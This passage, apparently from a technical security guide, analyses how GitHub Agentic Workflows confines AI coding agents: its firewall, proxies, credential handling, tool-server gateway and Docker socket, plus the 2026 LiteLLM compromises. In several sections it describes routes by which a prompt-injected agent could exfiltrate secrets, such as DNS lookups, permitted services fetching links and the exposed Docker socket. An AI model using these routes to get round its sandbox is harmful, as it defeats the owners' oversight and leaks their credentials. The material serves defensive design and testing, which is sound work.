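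A simpler network could make the firewall less dependent on its packet rules. METR evaluates AI models, and its guide *sandbox network isolation* describes networks marked "internal", whose containers can reach each other but not the internet. With the agent only on an internal network and Squid on both that network and an ordinary one, the agent would have no direct route to the internet even if AWF's rules were missing. METR warns that the setting does not work the same way with every sandbox provider, so builders have to test it.

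GitHub rejected using a network namespace without outside access because tool servers that start other processes would each need their own set-up. That objection made more sense when the agent could start containers, because an ordinary child process on Linux inherits its parent's network namespace and needs no set-up. The main loss from using such a namespace would be unencrypted requests from programs that ignore the proxy, since AWF already blocks their encrypted ones.

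GitHub's Copilot app for developers' own computers applies the same principle. GitHub (2026) says that the app's sandboxed shell gives an error and does not run if the operating system cannot enforce the requested policy. However, the sandbox is off until the owner switches it on.

### Counting the enforcement points

GitHub also claims that traffic passes through three enforcement points (the host's packet rules, the rules in the agent's namespace and Squid) and that an attacker must defeat all three to get data out. This claim is too strong, because the failure of only one can let data out.

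If the rules in the agent's namespace fail, for example because of a bug in the helper that sets them, the host's rules still drop direct connections.

If an attacker takes over Squid, the packet rules in the namespace and on the host give no protection, because the namespace rules send the agent's web traffic to Squid and the host rules let Squid connect anywhere. If Squid's list allows a domain by mistake, the packet rules won't block it either, because they contain no domain names.

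Deleting the host's rules requires root on the runner. The agent's web traffic might still be redirected to Squid after the rules are gone, but an attacker with root can also remove the redirection or change Squid's list.

All three points also depend on the runner's kernel, which applies both sets of packet rules and keeps the agent out of Squid's memory. A kernel flaw that gives the agent full control of the runner therefore defeats all three at once, so their chances of failure are not independent and can't simply be multiplied.

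Since July 2026, owners have had an alternative that removes part of this shared dependence. *Running AI agents in GitHub Actions with Docker Sandboxes* (Docker, 2026) describes how Agentic Workflows can run the agent in a Docker Sandboxes microVM, which has its own kernel and network stack. Docker tested this on GitHub's standard runner. In a run of just over 11 minutes, the agent ran a Java project's tests with a database in containers, found a bug that Docker had planted, and proposed a fix that changed only two files.

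If the network policy is enforced outside the microVM, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the agent's kernel must also escape through the hypervisor to remove the policy. Squid's code and the domain list remain single points of failure, whatever kernel the agent runs on. The microVM runtime also requires Docker account credentials in the repository's secrets, and self-hosted runners must support hardware virtualisation.

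### What a list of domains cannot decide

A domain list works best when the agent needs only a few single-purpose sites. It is much weaker for sites where anyone can have an account. If the list includes github.com, Squid allows access to an attacker's repository as well as the project's own. A domain list that permitted GitHub would not have stopped the agents that published internal screenshots there.

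According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, listing a domain also permits all its subdomains. An entry for pypi.org therefore covers upload.pypi.org, where people publish packages, although an agent that runs tests only needs to download them. If a hosting company gives each customer a subdomain, an entry for the company's domain permits every customer's subdomain. Owners can block particular subdomains, and blocked entries take priority, but they have to know which ones to block.

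GitHub's documentation also wrongly gives raw.githubusercontent.com as an example of a site that an entry for github.com permits. It is not a subdomain of github.com, so a rule that matches subdomains would not cover it. Another of GitHub's examples lists both domains. An owner who relied on the first example would probably just see a failed download, but the error is a good reason to test entries before depending on them.

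Agentic Workflows also uses the list to filter links. When GitHub cleans text, it replaces links to unlisted domains with "(redacted)", so a domain that an owner adds for a download is also allowed in links. This filtering still applies when the firewall is off.

Downloads from a permitted site can also be dangerous. A package registry carries packages from thousands of strangers, and Squid cannot detect which ones are malicious. GitHub (2026) introduced a separate package firewall in public preview on 20 October for its Enterprise Cloud customers. It sits between the runner or agent and the registries and inspects packages for signs of malicious activity. Administrators can also make it enforce a waiting period for new releases and check packages against GitHub's database of known malware and vulnerabilities. Runners and agents must be configured to use the firewall. Owners who set this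 up should also remove the public registries from the domain list, or the agent could download from them directly.

Some permitted services contact other addresses at a user's request. A translation site fetches the page it translates, and a chat service may fetch a link to show a preview. If the agent puts data in the link, the service can deliver the data to a domain that Squid would have refused, because only the connection to the permitted service passes through Squid. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that let an agent make an approved server contact an unapproved one.

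If strangers can receive data through a service on the allowlist, or if the service will fetch any address the agent chooses, it is usually safer for the agent to reach the service through a tool server that offers only the needed operation.

### What name lookups reveal

Before a program connects directly to a named site, it uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to ask a name server for the site's numeric address. AWF limits which name servers the agent can ask. If the owner named none, earlier versions used Google's, but by June 2026 AWF used those in the host's settings.

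This limit stops the agent from contacting an attacker's name server directly, but the agent can still send data out in lookups, even though GitHub presents the limit as protection against this. These lookups bypass Squid, and an approved server that does not know a name normally forwards the query to the server responsible for that domain. If an attacker owns the domain, the attacker receives the full name the agent looked up, including any data the agent put in it.

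A domain lookup can carry only a little data, but enough for a credential. Each part of a domain name can have up to 63 characters. A random 40-character token contains 240 bits, which take 48 characters in a case-insensitive encoding, so the whole token fits in one lookup.

AWF can also send lookups over an encrypted connection, which hides them from others on the network, but the approved server still passes each name on. Blocking outside lookups from the agent's container is a better remedy. Programs that use the proxy do not need these lookups, because they send Squid the domain name and Squid can look it up after checking the list. Alternatively, the builder can run a name server that answers only for listed domains. Either measure will break some programs that ignore the proxy.

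### Filtering names or reading the traffic

Squid could filter requests more precisely if it could read encrypted ones. AWF supports this through Squid's SSL Bump feature, which is off by default.

When a program opens an HTTPS connection, the website proves its identity with a certificate, which the program accepts if it trusts the *certificate authority* that signed it. With SSL Bump, AWF creates a new certificate authority for each run and makes the agent's container trust it. When the agent requests a website, Squid presents a certificate signed by this authority. Squid then decrypts the request, checks the page's full address and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection.

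| | Filtering by name | Reading decrypted traffic |
|---|---|---|
| What a rule can distinguish | Domains | Domains and the paths of pages |
| What the log shows for a permitted HTTPS request | Domain and port | Full address |
| Who can read the contents | The agent's program and the website | Squid as well |
| Additional trust | None | The new authority's private key, Squid's checks on real certificates, Squid's handling of the contents |
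| Programs that accept only a particular certificate | Work | Fail |

An owner can use this to permit only addresses under `https://github.com/myorg/`, for example, which excludes other people's repositories on the same site. Squid can also detect when the site named inside the encrypted request differs from the one the agent asked to connect to, which filtering by name alone cannot do.

The main drawback is that Squid becomes responsible for much more. Every password and private file the agent sends over these connections passes through Squid in readable form. Squid also has to check that each website is genuine, because the agent's programs now see only Squid's certificate. And it has to interpret far more data that an attacker may have written, which makes a flaw in its code easier to reach and more damaging.

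Anyone who obtained the authority's private key could impersonate any website to the agent's container. AWF limits this danger reasonably well because the authority's certificate lasts at most a day, only the agent's container trusts it, and AWF deletes the key when the run ends.

Even with decryption, AWF's rules examine addresses, but most uploaded data travels in the body of a request. GitHub considered mitmproxy, which can inspect bodies, but chose Squid, partly to preserve end-to-end encryption. AWF can also search outgoing addresses for credentials. This option is also off by default, and without decryption it can check little more than the domain of an HTTPS request. Like GitHub's redaction of secrets, it can miss a disguised credential.

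For most workflows, a short list of allowed domains without decryption is better. Decryption is justified when the agent must use a site that hosts many people's content and the URL path separates the permitted part from the rest. It is a poor choice when the same connections carry valuable credentials, unless the team trusts Squid with those credentials anyway.

### Checking that the firewall works

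A useful check needs one request that should succeed and one that should fail. If a team tests only the forbidden request, a broken network looks the same as a working firewall. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* suggests this pair:

`sudo awf --allow-domains github.com -- curl https://api.github.com/zen`

`sudo awf --allow-domains github.com -- curl --max-time 10 https://example.com`

The first should print a short sentence, and the second should fail. Anthropic's firewall script for Claude Code, reproduced by CodeFactor, includes a similar pair of checks. Right after setting its rules, the script tries to reach example.com and stops with an error if the connection succeeds. It then checks that GitHub is reachable. An agent runtime can do the same before every run with almost no overhead.

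These two requests test only the ordinary route through Squid. The following tests, run from the agent's container except where noted, cover the rest:

| Test | Result if the firewall works |
|---|---|
| Request a listed HTTPS site with the proxy settings removed | A connection error |
| Connect to an outside server on a port that AWF does not permit | No connection, and an entry marked FW_BLOCKED_OTHER in the kernel's log |
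| Send a lookup to an unapproved name server | No answer, and an entry marked FW_BLOCKED_UDP |
| Stop Squid from the host, then request a listed site | No connection |
| Try to change a packet rule or contact Docker | Failure in both cases |
| Try to edit the firewall's configuration or log | Failure |

The last test is necessary because the agent can write to /tmp, where AWF keeps its working files by default. File permissions should protect those files, but a team should confirm this on its own runner.

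A team can test whether DNS lookups leak data by using a domain whose name server it controls. The team looks up a random name under that domain from the agent's container and checks whether the name reaches the server. If AWF's published rules are the only limit on lookups, the name will probably reach it.

Error messages are poor evidence of what blocked a request. GitHub describes a refusal as a timeout in one guide and as a 403 error in another. A timeout can also mean that Squid has crashed. For unencrypted requests, curl may report success when it has only received Squid's refusal page. The strongest test is to send the forbidden request to a server that the team runs and confirm that nothing arrives.

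During normal use, the command `awf logs stats` counts allowed and refused requests for each domain. A refused request means the firewall worked, but the domain is worth checking because it may belong to a package site the owner forgot to list, or the agent may have been following an injected instruction to contact it. An allowed request to an unlisted domain means the configuration is wrong or Squid is not enforcing it. If a job installed new packages from the internet but left no entries in Squid's log, its traffic may have bypassed the proxy.

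The log is much less useful for spotting misuse of a permitted site. GitHub says that Squid records the full address of a refused upload, but without decryption an HTTPS entry contains only the domain and port. The log format in AGENTS.md also has no field for the amount of data, so a request for a small package and an upload of the whole repository to the same site would leave almost identical entries. A team that wants to notice large uploads also has to record the number of bytes sent.

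## Keeping credentials out of the agent's container

Neither the firewall nor redaction reliably stops a credential from leaving, so it is safer to keep credentials where the agent cannot read them. GitHub says it wanted agents in Agentic Workflows to have no access to secrets, and it moved the most valuable ones into helper containers. The agent can still use some of these credentials without seeing them. It can also read many of the runner's files.

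### Where a shell finds secrets

In an ordinary job, an agent that can run shell commands can find credentials without exploiting a vulnerability. It has the same access as the job's other programs, and common tools store their credentials in standard places.

| Place | Typical contents | How a command gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Model keys, repository token | Programs inherit these variables and can print them |
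| Configuration files | SSH keys, cloud logins, package-registry tokens | It opens a file at a well-known path |
| Process information in /proc | Other programs' environment variables | It reads a file that the kernel generates |
| Workflow logs | Secrets that an earlier step printed | It searches the log files |
| A cloud provider's metadata service | Temporary credentials for the machine's own cloud account | It sends a web request to a fixed address |

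GitHub names the first four as places where a prompt-injected agent could look for secrets. The metadata service matters mainly for self-hosted runners in a cloud. An agent can also find a secret by accident, for example when it prints the environment variables to see why a build fails.

### A model request through the API proxy

The agent program normally sends the model provider a key with every request. GitHub's *API Proxy Sidecar* describes how AWF, the firewall program, keeps that key in a separate container. With Claude Code, a request works like this:

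1. Before the agent starts, AWF gives the real key to the API proxy. The agent's container gets a placeholder and a variable, ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, that contains the proxy's address.
2. A start-up script checks that the agent's environment contains no real key and that the proxy responds. If either check fails, the agent does not run.
3. Claude Code sends its model request to the proxy, without the key.
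4. The proxy deletes any credentials in the request and adds the real key.
5. The proxy sends the request through Squid, which checks the provider's domain against the list.
6. The provider's answer returns through the proxy to Claude Code.

The agent program needs no changes if it reads the proxy's address from the variable, as the official OpenAI and Anthropic libraries do. Nous Research and LangChain apply the same idea to other services. In Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, the proxy decrypts all outgoing traffic and replaces a stand-in token with the real one. Decryption lets it cover programs that have no setting for a proxy address, but also lets it read everything they send. LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* adds credentials to requests that match its configuration.

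Deleting any credentials the agent supplies also prevents a less obvious leak, in which an injected instruction gives the agent an attacker's key and private text ends up in the attacker's account with the same provider. But the provider's domain has to be on Squid's allowlist, and GitHub describes no rule that reserves it for the API proxy. Without such a rule, the agent could contact the provider directly through Squid and use the attacker's key. A builder can prevent this by making Squid accept requests for that domain only from the API proxy's address.

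The key also exists outside the proxy, because AWF writes it to a Docker configuration file on the runner's disk. The agent's container shares /tmp, so if that file is there with AWF's other working files, only file permissions protect it.

### Tokens for GitHub and the tool servers

GitHub's accounts of the other tokens are less consistent. In *Under the hood*, only the gateway has the tool servers' credentials, and it passes each one to the server that needs it. But GitHub's *Authentication Architecture* shows a GitHub token in the agent's own environment, for use by tool servers. A small library removes the token from a program's environment when the program first reads it. This makes later commands less likely to find the token, but it stays in the first program's memory.

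The difference may exist because *Authentication Architecture* covers only AWF, which people can also use outside Agentic Workflows. A reviewer can check which variables are present by listing their names in the agent's container during a test run.

GitHub now recommends a mode called gh-proxy for GitHub operations. According to GitHub's *Authentication*, a proxy supplies the token for the agent's `gh` commands and can limit them to particular repositories.

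### The confused deputy

Until March 2026, GitHub stated that the API proxy kept tokens out of the agent's container "so that they cannot be exfiltrated in a prompt-injection attack". Cox and colleagues (2026) replaced this with a warning that the proxy "should not be treated as a separate caller-authentication boundary", meaning that it does not check which program in the container sent a request.

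If the agent installs a package that contains malicious code and a test runs it, the code can send its own requests to the proxy, which adds the key as usual. These requests can run up the bill or exhaust the account's request limit. The steps GitHub describes don't include checking which of the provider's operations a request uses, so if the key can also read files that colleagues have stored with the provider, the malicious code may be able to read them too.

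This is an example of the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with some authority uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a directory that held billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler had no way to check whether it was using its permission for the intended purpose, so the user did not need to steal the permission or break into the compiler.

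The agent can also be a confused deputy. In the Noma Labs demonstration, the person who filed the public issue could not read the private repository, but the agent could, and it did so at that person's request. Hiding the token from the agent would not have prevented this.

A password for the proxy would not solve the problem, because the agent program would need the password and other code running as the same user could usually find it. Stand-in tokens like those in iron-proxy have the same limit. They are useless outside the sandbox, but any program inside it that can read them can use them.

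A stronger remedy is to run the agent's commands in a separate container from the agent program, as Perot and Chen did with Hermes Agent, and to give the command container no route to the API proxy. Malicious test code then cannot send model requests directly. It can still put instructions in its output for the agent to read, so the key also needs a spending limit and as few permissions as possible.

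The API proxy is well worth having even without these additions. An attacker who cannot copy the key can use it only while the job runs, and only through a proxy that records the requests. With a copied key, the attacker could continue from any computer until someone noticed.

### What chroot mode exposes

Keeping secrets from an agent would be easier if its container held only the project's code, but the agent also needs the programs and settings on the runner. Reinstalling them in the container would repeat the work of earlier steps and require more domains on the firewall's allowlist. GitHub therefore mounts host directories under /host in the agent's container and uses chroot to make /host the agent's root directory.

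GitHub's descriptions disagree about which files this exposes:

| Description | Host files the agent can read | Host files the agent can change | What GitHub hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Under the hood* | The whole file system, except hidden paths | Only what the job needs | Selected paths, under empty directories |
| *Security Architecture* | Some system directories, the home directory and /tmp | The home directory and /tmp | No list given |
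| *Chroot Mode* | Six system directories, four items in /etc, the home directory and /tmp | The home directory and /tmp | Docker's socket, at two paths |

A credential in an unexpected place is exposed if GitHub hides only chosen paths, but not if it mounts only chosen directories. GitHub's *Chroot Mode* gives the most detailed list and takes the second, safer approach, but it still exposes the home directory.

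GitHub rates that exposure as high risk because the agent can read and change SSH keys and AWS logins there. It could also alter a settings file that a later step loads outside the container. On GitHub's hosted runners, the home directory contains only what came with the machine and what the job's steps added. A self-hosted runner may have credentials from months of other work.

GitHub advises keeping secrets in environment variables instead of files. By itself, this may only move a secret from one place the agent can read to another. GitHub says in *Sandbox Configuration* that AWF passes all environment variables to the agent's container, but *Security Architecture* mentions only a subset. When the API proxy is on, AWF withholds the model keys, but a custom secret that an owner sets for the whole job may still reach the container. It is safer to give such a secret only to the step that needs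 it, and to check that the step doesn't save it to disk.

A team can resolve these contradictions for its own version by planting fake secrets. It puts a different random string in each of the home directory, /tmp, /etc, /var and a job-wide environment variable, then searches for all of them from the agent's container. A real secret would be exposed in any location whose string turns up.

### Limiting what a stolen token can do

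Some credentials will still leak, so their permissions and lifetime matter. Suppose an organisation has 40 private repositories and ten agent workflows, and an attacker steals a token five minutes into a 20-minute job. In one setup, all ten workflows share a 30-day-old token that can read and write every repository and is valid for a year from issue. In the other, each job gets its own read-only token for one repository, which GitHub revokes when the job ends.

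| | Shared one-year token | Read-only token for one job |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories the attacker can read | 40 | 1 |
| Repositories the attacker can change | 40 | 0 |
| Time left to use it | 335 days | 15 minutes |
| Workflows that could have leaked it | 10 | 1 |
| Effect of revoking it early | Ten workflows stop | One run stops |

The shared token remains useful about 32,000 times as long. But 15 minutes is enough time to copy a repository, so a short lifetime does little to keep secret anything the token can read. Narrow scope protects that data better. With the job's own token, the attacker gains almost nothing, because the agent could already read that repository. A short lifetime mainly prevents an attacker from returning later to read new code or make changes.

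GitHub Agentic Workflows can issue tokens of the second kind through a *GitHub App*, an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. GitHub creates a token at the start of the workflow, limits it to the current repository by default, and revokes it at the end even if the workflow fails. An owner can also give each type of output its own App, so the token used to post comments cannot start other workflows.

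Two settings can undermine this. If an owner stores a personal token under the name `GH_AW_GITHUB_TOKEN`, any workflow that does not specify another token uses it by default for GitHub operations, so a token meant for one workflow can unintentionally become shared. The `ignore-if-missing` option makes a workflow fall back to this token when the App's key is unavailable. Without the option, the job fails, which is safer if the fallback token has broader permissions.

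A GitHub App creates short-lived tokens with a private key that does not expire with the job, so anyone who steals the key can create new tokens. For model providers, owners can avoid storing a key by using *OpenID Connect* (OIDC). GitHub issues a signed statement that identifies the repository and workflow, and the provider exchanges it for a temporary credential. In an ordinary workflow, the agent's code could receive that credential. AWF instead makes the exchange inside the API proxy, which renews the credential after 75 per cent of its lifetime. This works with Azure, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. After switching to OIDC, the owner should revoke the old key, because anyone who has a copy can still use it.

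### The LiteLLM compromises of 2026

A model proxy is an attractive target because it holds keys that its users deliberately keep out of other places. LiteLLM, an open-source proxy that many teams use to reach several model providers, was compromised twice in 2026. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March. LiteLLM then built a new release system with isolated environments and stronger checks, according to its *Security Update* (2026).

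The second compromise began in May, when the company accidentally published a file that contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It removed the file but did not revoke the key, as Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. In October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and take a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's repositories. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Wang (2026) counts three stolen GitHub tokens in all.

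*LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it. An approval rule gives little protection when one attacker can act as both author and reviewer. The tokens were OAuth tokens from GitHub's command-line program, which carry a user's broad access. Agentic Workflows rejects these tokens in its two main token settings because owners cannot narrow the tokens' permissions enough for automation.

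LiteLLM's official release system built and signed the malicious version on 21 October, so a valid signature gave users no warning. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the malware took SSH keys, cloud logins, environment variables and the provider keys in the LiteLLM proxy's database, and requested credentials from cloud metadata services. It ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even if nobody started LiteLLM.

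The package was online for less than two hours, but the security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. A token that expired with a 20-minute job would probably have been useless by then, unless the malware was still running and could steal a new one.

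In a similar attack, GitHub's API proxy would expose less than a LiteLLM server that many teams share, because each proxy handles one job and holds only that job's keys. But a malicious proxy image could still reach many jobs before anyone noticed, unless the jobs' owners had pinned the image to a known hash.

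## Running tool servers in separate containers behind a gateway

Like the API proxy, a tool server holds a credential and uses it on the agent's behalf, but it is often written outside the project. A workflow might use three servers from different authors, one to read GitHub issues, another to search a library's documentation and a third to query a database. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs each server in its own container and puts the gateway between those containers and the agent.

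### Why tool servers get their own containers

Some tool servers are web services that accept requests over HTTP. Others, called *stdio servers*, are local programs that read requests from standard input and write answers to standard output. On a developer's computer, the agent program usually starts a stdio server as a child process under the developer's account. The server can then read the developer's files, and the agent may be able to read the server's token from the server's memory or environment variables.

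Separate containers remove this access in both directions. They also protect the servers from each other, so a flaw in the documentation search does not expose the database password. Such flaws seem to be common. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* cites assessments in which 43 per cent of servers had a flaw that could let a caller run commands. The percentage is uncertain, because Docker took it from others and sells protection against such flaws. But the agent may pass on arguments from an issue written by a stranger, so even a server that isn't malicious can receive hostile requests.

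### One call to a tool server and back

In the issue-fixing example, the agent needs the discussion under an older issue. By this point the gateway has read a configuration that describes every server, and has written a second configuration for the agent. The agent's version contains the gateway's web address for each server and a key for the gateway, but none of the servers' tokens. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture* and GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, the call then goes through these steps:

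1. The agent program puts the tool's name, `issue_read`, and the issue's number in a request to the gateway.
2. The request goes to Squid, because the agent's container has no other way out. Squid finds the gateway's host name, `host.docker.internal`, on the list of permitted domains. It connects to port 80 on the runner, which leads to the gateway's container.
3. The gateway checks the key and reads the server's name from the request's address.
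4. If the server isn't running yet, the gateway tells Docker to start its container, with the token in an environment variable.
5. The gateway writes the request to the server's standard input. The server fetches the discussion from GitHub and writes it to its standard output.
6. The gateway removes any items that its policy hides from the agent and returns the rest.
7. The agent program adds the text to the model's message list.

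By default, a server has 30 seconds to start and 60 seconds to respond. The gateway can save a response larger than 512 KB to a file and return the file's path. The agent's container then needs access to the directory containing the file.

The key, like a password for the API proxy, gives little protection against other code inside the agent's container. It is more useful against other computers, which may be able to contact the gateway on a self-hosted runner because Docker normally publishes a container's port on all the machine's network addresses.

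GitHub's account of the server's internet connection in step 5 is less clear. GitHub says that Squid enforces a list of domains for each tool server's container, but its diagram places the tool servers outside the firewall's private network, and the host's packet rules cover only traffic from that network. A team can check whether the list is enforced by trying to reach an unlisted site from inside a tool server's container.

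### What the specification requires

GitHub still labels the specification a draft. For stdio servers, it requires the gateway to:

- run each server in a separate container and stop the containers when the gateway shuts down
- keep the servers' input and output streams, environment variables and open files separate
- prevent the containers from communicating with each other
- prevent servers from reading each other's configuration, sharing credentials or calling each other's tools
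- keep one container's failure from affecting the others

The gateway must also refuse to run a stdio server outside a container. GitHub's reasons are isolation, portability and control over versions. Isolation is the strongest reason, because the server would otherwise have to run as a process in the gateway's own container, which also holds every other server's token.

These rules still permit some weak configurations. An owner can mount a host directory in a server's container, and the specification doesn't forbid any path. Two servers that share a writable directory can exchange data through it, despite the ban on communication. Under the specification, containers enforce limits on memory and processor time, but it only recommends setting them. Containers on Docker's default network can normally contact each other, so a gateway that starts servers there has to take an extra step to separate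 them.

For HTTP servers, the gateway only forwards requests. Whoever runs the server decides how to isolate it, and two HTTP servers in the same process would share everything.

The rules on starting servers contradict each other. The gateway is supposed to start a container when the first request for it arrives, but it must also refuse all requests if any configured server fails to start. This check is impossible if containers start only on request, so a builder who wants to enforce the second rule has to start every server before the agent runs.

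### Limiting the tools an agent can call

A *tool allowlist* names the operations an agent may use on a server. In one of GitHub's examples, the agent can read issues, list commits and search code, but cannot delete the repository or change its branch rules. If the owner gives no list, the specification permits every tool.

Under the specification, the gateway passes the list on to the agent's configuration but is not required to reject calls to unlisted tools. If only the agent program applies the list, malicious code with the gateway's key can ignore it. GitHub says unlisted tools are blocked but doesn't say which component blocks them. A team can test whether the gateway does by sending it a request for a harmless unlisted tool straight from the agent's container.

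The tool server's token is a firmer limit because GitHub enforces its permissions no matter which program sends the request. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* likewise argues that production systems need enforcement beyond the gateway.

An allowlist also covers only tool names, so a new version of the server could make `search_code` do something else under the same name. GitHub's sample configurations use images labelled `latest`, so the code can change without the workflow changing. Pinning the image to a hash prevents this. Pirch and colleagues recommend that runtimes also prevent changes to registered tools, record where each tool came from and check its arguments.

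### Guard policies for integrity and secrecy

GitHub's gateway can apply a *guard policy*, which filters data by integrity and secrecy. *Integrity* means how much the repository's owners trust the source of an item, and *secrecy* concerns where data from a repository may go. A guard policy can separate a maintainer's comment from a stranger's, which a tool allowlist cannot do because the agent reads both with the same tool.

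The gateway gives each item from GitHub an integrity level, listed here from highest to lowest:

| Level | Items |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| approved | Anything from owners, members, collaborators or recognised bots; pull requests in a public repository that do not come from a fork; everything in private repositories |
| unapproved | Items from earlier contributors and first-time contributors |
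| none | Items from anyone else |
| blocked | Items from users whom the owner has blocked |

Suppose a company named Acme has a public repository, `acme/parser`, and a private one, `acme/test-data`. Its workflow for fixing issues could have this policy, in the format of GitHub's *MCP Gateway* (2026):

```json
"github": {
  "guard-policies": {
    "allow-only": {
      "repos": ["acme/parser", "acme/test-data"],
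      "min-integrity": "approved",
      "approval-labels": ["checked"],
      "blocked-users": ["known-spammer"]
    }
  }
},
"safeoutputs": {
  "guard-policies": {
    "write-sink": {
      "accept": ["private:acme/parser", "private:acme/test-data"]
    }
  }
}
```

A stranger's bug report has the level "none", so the gateway removes it from the GitHub server's answer before the agent sees it. If a maintainer adds the label `checked`, the report rises to "approved" and the agent can read it. The owner can also name labels that lower an item to "none", and these override any approval label. No label can unblock an item from `known-spammer`.

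This is a sensible use of human review, because a person reads the text before the agent does. However, the published rules check only whether the label is present, so the stranger can edit the report after the maintainer has approved it without losing the approval.

The levels also depend on who posted the text, not who wrote it. If a maintainer pastes a stranger's error log into a comment, the log counts as approved. In a private repository, all text counts as approved, including text that an automatic import copied from customers' emails.

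Text can also reach the agent without passing through the gateway. GitHub describes a separate stage that cleans the text of the issue that triggered the workflow, then passes it to the agent. This neutralises mentions, tags and unlisted links, but an injected instruction in plain English would remain. A guard policy filters only what the GitHub server returns later, so an owner who wants a person to check every report should trigger the workflow when a label is added, not when an issue is opened.

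The second half of the policy deals with secrecy. The safe-outputs server accepts a write only if its list matches the secrecy labels that the agent carries. GitHub tells owners to make this list match the repositories in the first half. With matching lists, the gateway in the example would let the agent propose a public comment on `acme/parser` after reading Acme's private test data. The repository list still blocks access to Acme's other private repositories, which might have prevented the leak in the Noma Labs demonstration. For stricter secrecy, Acme could use separate workflows for the private and public repositories.

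If an owner sets `repos` to "all", the matching entry for writes is an asterisk, which accepts everything, so the policy does not protect secrecy.

### What the Docker socket gives the gateway

The gateway needs Docker to start tool servers. According to its instructions, the owner has to mount the *Docker socket* in the gateway's container. Programs send requests to the Docker daemon through this Unix socket, which is normally the file `/var/run/docker.sock`.

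By default, the daemon runs as root and carries out any request from any program that can connect to its socket, so access to the socket effectively gives a program administrator power over the host. The program can start a container that can read the host's files. It can also read a running container's environment variables, run a command inside it, change its network or stop it. In Agentic Workflows, an attacker with access to the socket could take the model provider's key from the API proxy, shut down Squid or connect the agent to an unrestricted network.

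Hardening the gateway's container in the usual ways does not reduce this power. Even if the gateway runs as an unprivileged user without capabilities, the daemon still acts with its own privileges. Mounting the socket read-only does not help either, because it prevents changes to the socket file but does not restrict the requests sent through it.

The gateway is therefore part of the trusted computing base for everything on that machine, including protections unrelated to tools. Only the gateway is both as powerful as the awf program and as exposed to the agent as Squid, because it holds the socket while processing agent requests and tool server responses throughout the run.

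Gen Agent Trust Hub's *gh-aw-mcp-gateway* (2026), an automated audit of the gateway's documentation, warns that the socket could lead to compromise of the host and rates the overall risk as medium. That rating seems fair for a virtual machine that is discarded after one job, but it is too lenient for a self-hosted machine that runs many jobs, because an attacker could wait there for the next job's secrets.

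### Starting servers without the host's socket

A builder can limit the gateway's power in several ways, but with any of them, an attacker who takes over the gateway still sees every tool call and can change the answers.

| Arrangement | What a compromised gateway still controls | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Host's Docker socket | The whole machine | No extra set-up |
| Restricted socket proxy | Containers that the proxy's rules permit | Another trusted program, with strict rules to maintain |
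| Rootless daemon | That daemon's containers and its user's files | More complicated networking and resource limits |
| Daemon in a microVM | Everything in the microVM | Memory for another kernel, hardware virtualisation |
| Servers started in advance | The running servers' operations | Memory for idle servers, no restart by the gateway |
| Servers on another machine | The operations those servers offer | Network delay, another machine to secure |

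**A restricted socket proxy** sits between the gateway and the Docker socket and forwards only certain requests. Checking only the type of request is nearly useless, because the gateway has to create containers, and the dangerous options are in the details of those requests. The proxy also has to check the image, mounts, user, privileges and network. A simpler design accepts only the name of a server and starts it from a fixed template. The proxy also has to prevent the gateway from inspecting or entering containers that the gateway did not create.

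**A rootless daemon** runs as an ordinary user, so root inside its containers has only that user's rights on the host. This protects the other helpers only if they run under a different daemon, because a gateway can control containers that share its daemon. The user must also be unable to become root, so on GitHub's standard runners the daemon would need a separate account. Rootless Docker also depends on user namespaces, which expose more of the kernel to attack.

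**A daemon inside a microVM** puts a hypervisor between the gateway and the host. In the Docker Sandboxes integration, the agent has a private daemon of this kind. The gateway and tool servers need a separate microVM, because an agent that shared their daemon could read the tool servers' tokens. Rojas reports that the October release of Agentic Workflows also supports running a daemon inside a container (Docker-in-Docker) on self-hosted runners. This keeps the gateway away from the host's daemon, but the outer container usually needs broad privileges, so the barrier is much weaker than a hypervisor.

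**Starting the servers in advance** is probably the easiest improvement for a workflow with two or three tools. A trusted start-up program launches every server before the agent runs, then exits. The gateway connects to the servers over HTTP and should not need the socket, because it has no containers to start. The start-up program has to isolate the servers as the specification requires for stdio servers. It should also give each server its token directly, so that the gateway doesn't have to hold the tokens.

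**Running the servers on another machine** also protects their tokens from a kernel flaw on the runner. The gateway can identify itself with a signed OIDC token from GitHub. According to the specification, the gateway doesn't verify the signature, so the server must. Otherwise, anyone who can reach the server could use a forged token. Like a shared LiteLLM server, a remote server for many teams is a more valuable target for attackers.

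### Docker's gateway and tools in WebAssembly

Docker (2025) introduced its open-source *MCP Gateway* in July 2025. It works with any agent that supports MCP. Like GitHub's gateway, it starts servers in containers and makes them available at a single address. Whoever runs it chooses which servers and which of their tools to offer, so one gateway might provide only a web search and three Wikipedia operations.

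Docker's gateway can search requests and answers for text that looks like a secret, check an image's signature before running it, and log calls, but the owner has to switch on each of these features. A valid signature does not rule out malicious code, as the LiteLLM attack showed. GitHub's guard policies rank authors by trust, though only for data from GitHub, and Docker's announcement does not list a similar feature.

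GitLab's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025) describes a flaw that let a malicious website use the tools behind Docker's gateway through a visitor's browser. The gateway was vulnerable only when it accepted network connections, not in its default mode, which used standard input and output. A gateway that accepts network connections therefore needs to authenticate its callers, even if it is meant only for programs on the same computer.

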